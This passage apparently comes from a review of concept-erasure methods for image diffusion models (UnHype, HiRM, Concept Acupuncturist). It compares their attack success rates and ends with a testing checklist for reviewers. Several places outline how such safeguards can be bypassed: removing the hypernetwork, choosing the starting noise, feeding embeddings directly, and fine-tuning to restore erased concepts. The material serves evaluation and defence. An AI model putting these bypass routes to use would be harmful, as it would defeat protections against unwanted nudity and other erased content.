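In one paper, the attack looks about six times as effective against AdvUnlearn and STEREO as it does in another. The papers may have used different prompts, detector thresholds or copies of the models. If UnHype ran its own test with the same setup that produced the scores it borrowed, its 0% result may partly reflect a weak attack.

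UnHype has better evidence on ordinary prompts. On the 4,703 I2P prompts, it reduced NudeNet detections from 743 to 8, with no loss in FID or CLIP score. When it erased 100 celebrities at once, the target was still recognisable in 0.46% of images. The synonyms tested for three erased object classes still produced the object in 7.67% of images on average. These results support a claim that ordinary English prompts rarely produce the erased concepts while the hypernetwork is running.

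These results don't support a claim about the weights, which are unchanged. Anyone who downloads the model can delete the hypernetwork, and Wójcik and colleagues themselves call control during generation "typically unreliable" because users can often bypass it. An attacker who chooses the starting noise may not even need to delete the hypernetwork. If it treats an empty prompt as harmless, its adapter will be close to zero and the sampler will behave like the original model. A starting-noise test would therefore be more informative than another 95 text prompts.

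### HiRM: a text-encoder edit with a stated use

HiRM retrains only the first block of the CLIP text encoder, but its training loss looks at the output of the final block. For a prompt about the erased concept, it pulls each token's final vector $h_i$ towards a target $r_i$:

$$\mathcal L=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\|h_i-a\,r_i\|^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $a$ sets the strength. The HiRM-R version uses random directions as targets, while HiRM-S uses targets with a meaning, such as "painting" for Van Gogh.

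Lee and colleagues tested nudity erasure with three text attacks. Ring-A-Bell appears as a range because they used three versions of it.

| Success rate (%) | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.47–95.79 | 78.17 | 67.90 |
| HiRM-R | 0.00–2.11 | 22.54 | 8.00 |
| HiRM-S | 0.00–1.05 | 19.01 | 3.30 |

The near-zero results are for Ring-A-Bell, an attack closely related to HiRM-S's training. HiRM-S finds a harmless target for nudity by subtracting a concept direction, which it computes in the same way as Ring-A-Bell. This similarity probably explains only part of the result, since HiRM-R does almost as well with random targets. UnlearnDiffAtk is still the better guide because it searches for attacks using the model under test. It succeeded in about a fifth of cases, so the results support a claim of substantially reduced risk from text attacks,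 but not of near-complete protection.

Two parts of the evaluation are better than usual. Lee's group checked the images with both NudeNet and a vision-language model. RECE matched HiRM-R under NudeNet but did worse under the vision-language model, so the choice of detector affected the ranking. For styles and objects, the group also used the completion and added-noise probes from *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, which neither HUB nor eval-unlearn includes.

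The nudity comparison, however, uses only text attacks. It also omits AdvUnlearn, the most obvious competitor because, like HiRM, it can edit the text encoder. The most important missing test is to pass a finished embedding directly to the denoising network, which HiRM leaves unchanged. The result would matter for any service that accepts embeddings.

Lee and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by stating that they expect people to use HiRM in "provider- or platform-controlled deployments", where an operator can stop users from replacing the encoder. The evidence fits that use much better than it would a claim about downloadable weights.

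The edited encoder also works in FLUX.1-dev without further training, though less well. The rate on one version of Ring-A-Bell fell from 88.42% to 37.89%, and the rate on I2P prompts fell from 4.49% to 3.23%. Lee's group summarise this as a reduction of nearly 50%, which fits the Ring-A-Bell results, but the drop on I2P is only 28%. FLUX also reads the prompt with a second encoder, T5, which HiRM does not edit, so some information about the concept may still reach the image generator.

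### Concept Acupuncturist: an audit that resembles the training

*Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classifier can judge an image differently than a person does. It proposes also examining the features that sparse autoencoders extract from inside the network.

Their erasure method uses the same tool. It finds features that are more active for prompts about the concept than for other prompts, reverses them, and trains one cross-attention block to reproduce the altered output. In an early experiment, reversing a single feature removed nudity. For churches, reversing any one of the five most active features was not enough, so the method has to change several together.

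The paper proposes two internal scores. One, the Feature Overlap score, compares the most active features before and after erasure:

$$\text{FO}=\frac{(1-r_c)+r_{\neg c}}{2}$$

Here $r_c$ is the share of the most active features that stay the same for prompts about the concept, and $r_{\neg c}$ is the share for other prompts. A perfect edit scores 1. An untouched model scores 0.5 because both shares are 1, but so does a model whose features have all changed, because both shares are 0. Testers should therefore publish the two shares separately.

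A high score is also weak evidence for this method because training changes the same features that the score measures, in the same block. The concept could survive in another block, or in a form that the autoencoder doesn't detect. Xiahou and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may favour methods based on sparse autoencoders, and recommend using the scores alongside tests of the images. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* uses its audit during training, so it too needs a different audit as its test.

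The main result is for SDXL-Turbo, a model that can generate an image in one step. The method's success rate for forgetting, averaged over four concepts, was 36.34 percentage points higher than the best competitor's. Part of this lead may come from the choice of model. Xiahou's group notes that methods designed for older versions of Stable Diffusion, such as ESD, work much less well on SDXL-Turbo. The group also reports gains on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the older methods should be at less of a disadvantage.

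The paper's threat model covers two situations. In the first, attackers can only send text to a hosted model. In the second, they download the weights and have full control, but the developer takes no responsibility for what happens if someone changes those weights. This limit is clear, but the tests must still cover attacks that leave the weights unchanged, such as searching for a word vector or starting noise that brings the concept back. The limit also means the paper can't claim permanent erasure. It describes parameter editing as something that "permanently modifies the model", but ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated pictures has brought back concepts that other methods had erased by editing weights.

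### A checklist for reviewers

No agreed standard exists for testing concept erasure. In 2026, Mansi and colleagues still described a "fragmented evaluation landscape", and Moon and colleagues note that even the word "concept" has no standard definition. The checklist below combines advice and practice from several sources. The last column gives the claim that a good result would support, using church as the example concept.

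| Check | Who recommends or uses it | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The paper defines the concept, the copy of the model and the attacker | Carlini and colleagues | "Churches, as defined in our guide, in this copy, against this attacker" |
| 2. Plain prompts with many seeds and every available sampler | Komaei Koma and colleagues; *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* | "The word 'church' rarely produces a church" |
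| 3. Synonyms, narrower kinds and other languages | Saha and colleagues; Moon and colleagues | "Readable prompts of these kinds, in these languages, rarely produce a church" |
| 4. A token search on the erased model that includes the whole defence | Tramèr and colleagues; Chin and colleagues | "An attacker who can enter only text succeeds in at most x% of cases at this budget" |
| 5. A vector learned on the erased model | Pham and colleagues; Weng and colleagues | "Learned word vectors rarely produce a church" |
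| 6. Pictures, half-finished images and starting noise | *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*; Weng and colleagues | "These other inputs rarely produce a church" |
| 7. Fine-tuning on unrelated pictures | Suriyakumar and colleagues | "The erasure survives this amount of ordinary fine-tuning" |
| 8. Proof that each attack works on an unprotected or already broken model | Carlini and colleagues | "These attacks work elsewhere but failed here" |
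| 9. A detector that people have checked, and results combined case by case | Komaei Koma and colleagues; Carlini and colleagues | "At least one attack succeeded in k of n cases" |
| 10. Retention tests that include closely related concepts | Moon and colleagues | "The model still draws castles and town squares" |
| 11. The same attacks on a model that never learned the concept | Pham and colleagues | "These attacks found no more trace of churches than in a model that never learned them" |

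Checks 1, 8, 9 and 10 apply to every claim, and the others depend on what the developer wants to claim. A claim about a hosted service that accepts only text also needs checks 2 to 4, while a claim about the weights needs all eleven. Passing all eleven still doesn't justify the words "permanently removed", because a later attack may recover the concept.

If a paper doesn't describe how a test was done, a reviewer should also treat the result as missing. For instance, if the paper doesn't explain how a search handled an adapter, check 4 is still open, however low the reported rate. The developer can often settle the question with a sentence and a link to the code.

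### Objections to a demanding standard

The searches take the most compute in such a suite, but their published running times are manageable. At the speeds that Liu and colleagues measured, 200 cases would take about 13 hours with UnlearnDiffAtk on one graphics card, and less than four hours with RECALL. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the searches could turn this into several days. For comparison, Moon and colleagues needed 476 hours on one card to erase a single concept with Selective Amnesia, and 106 minutes with ESD.

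Labelling images and adapting attacks take people's time, which may be harder to find than computing power. Agents such as STACE can help propose and run tests. A small research group can also make a narrower claim and skip the checks it doesn't need, but a lack of time doesn't justify making a broad claim without the evidence.

A second objection is that no method could pass. This may be true at present for the strongest claim, and it may be impossible to erase a concept completely without damaging related ones. But the standard doesn't set a single pass mark. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, for example, gradient ascent resisted most of the probes but damaged unrelated concepts. A paper could report both results and let readers decide whether the protection was worth the damage. Tests that every method fails are also useful, because they show developers what to work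 on next.

Partial protection is clearly still useful. A service whose users type ordinary prompts will produce far fewer unwanted images if detections fall from 743 to 8, even if a determined attacker can still succeed. Partial methods can also work better together. On FLUX.1-dev, Lee and colleagues found that one version of Ring-A-Bell succeeded against ESD in 41.05% of cases and against HiRM-R in 37.89%, but against the two combined in only 12.63%.

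This is a good argument for using imperfect methods, and the checklist allows them as long as the developer describes the protection as partial and names the people it protects against. An operator who knows the figure is 12.63% can plan for it, for example by adding an image filter.
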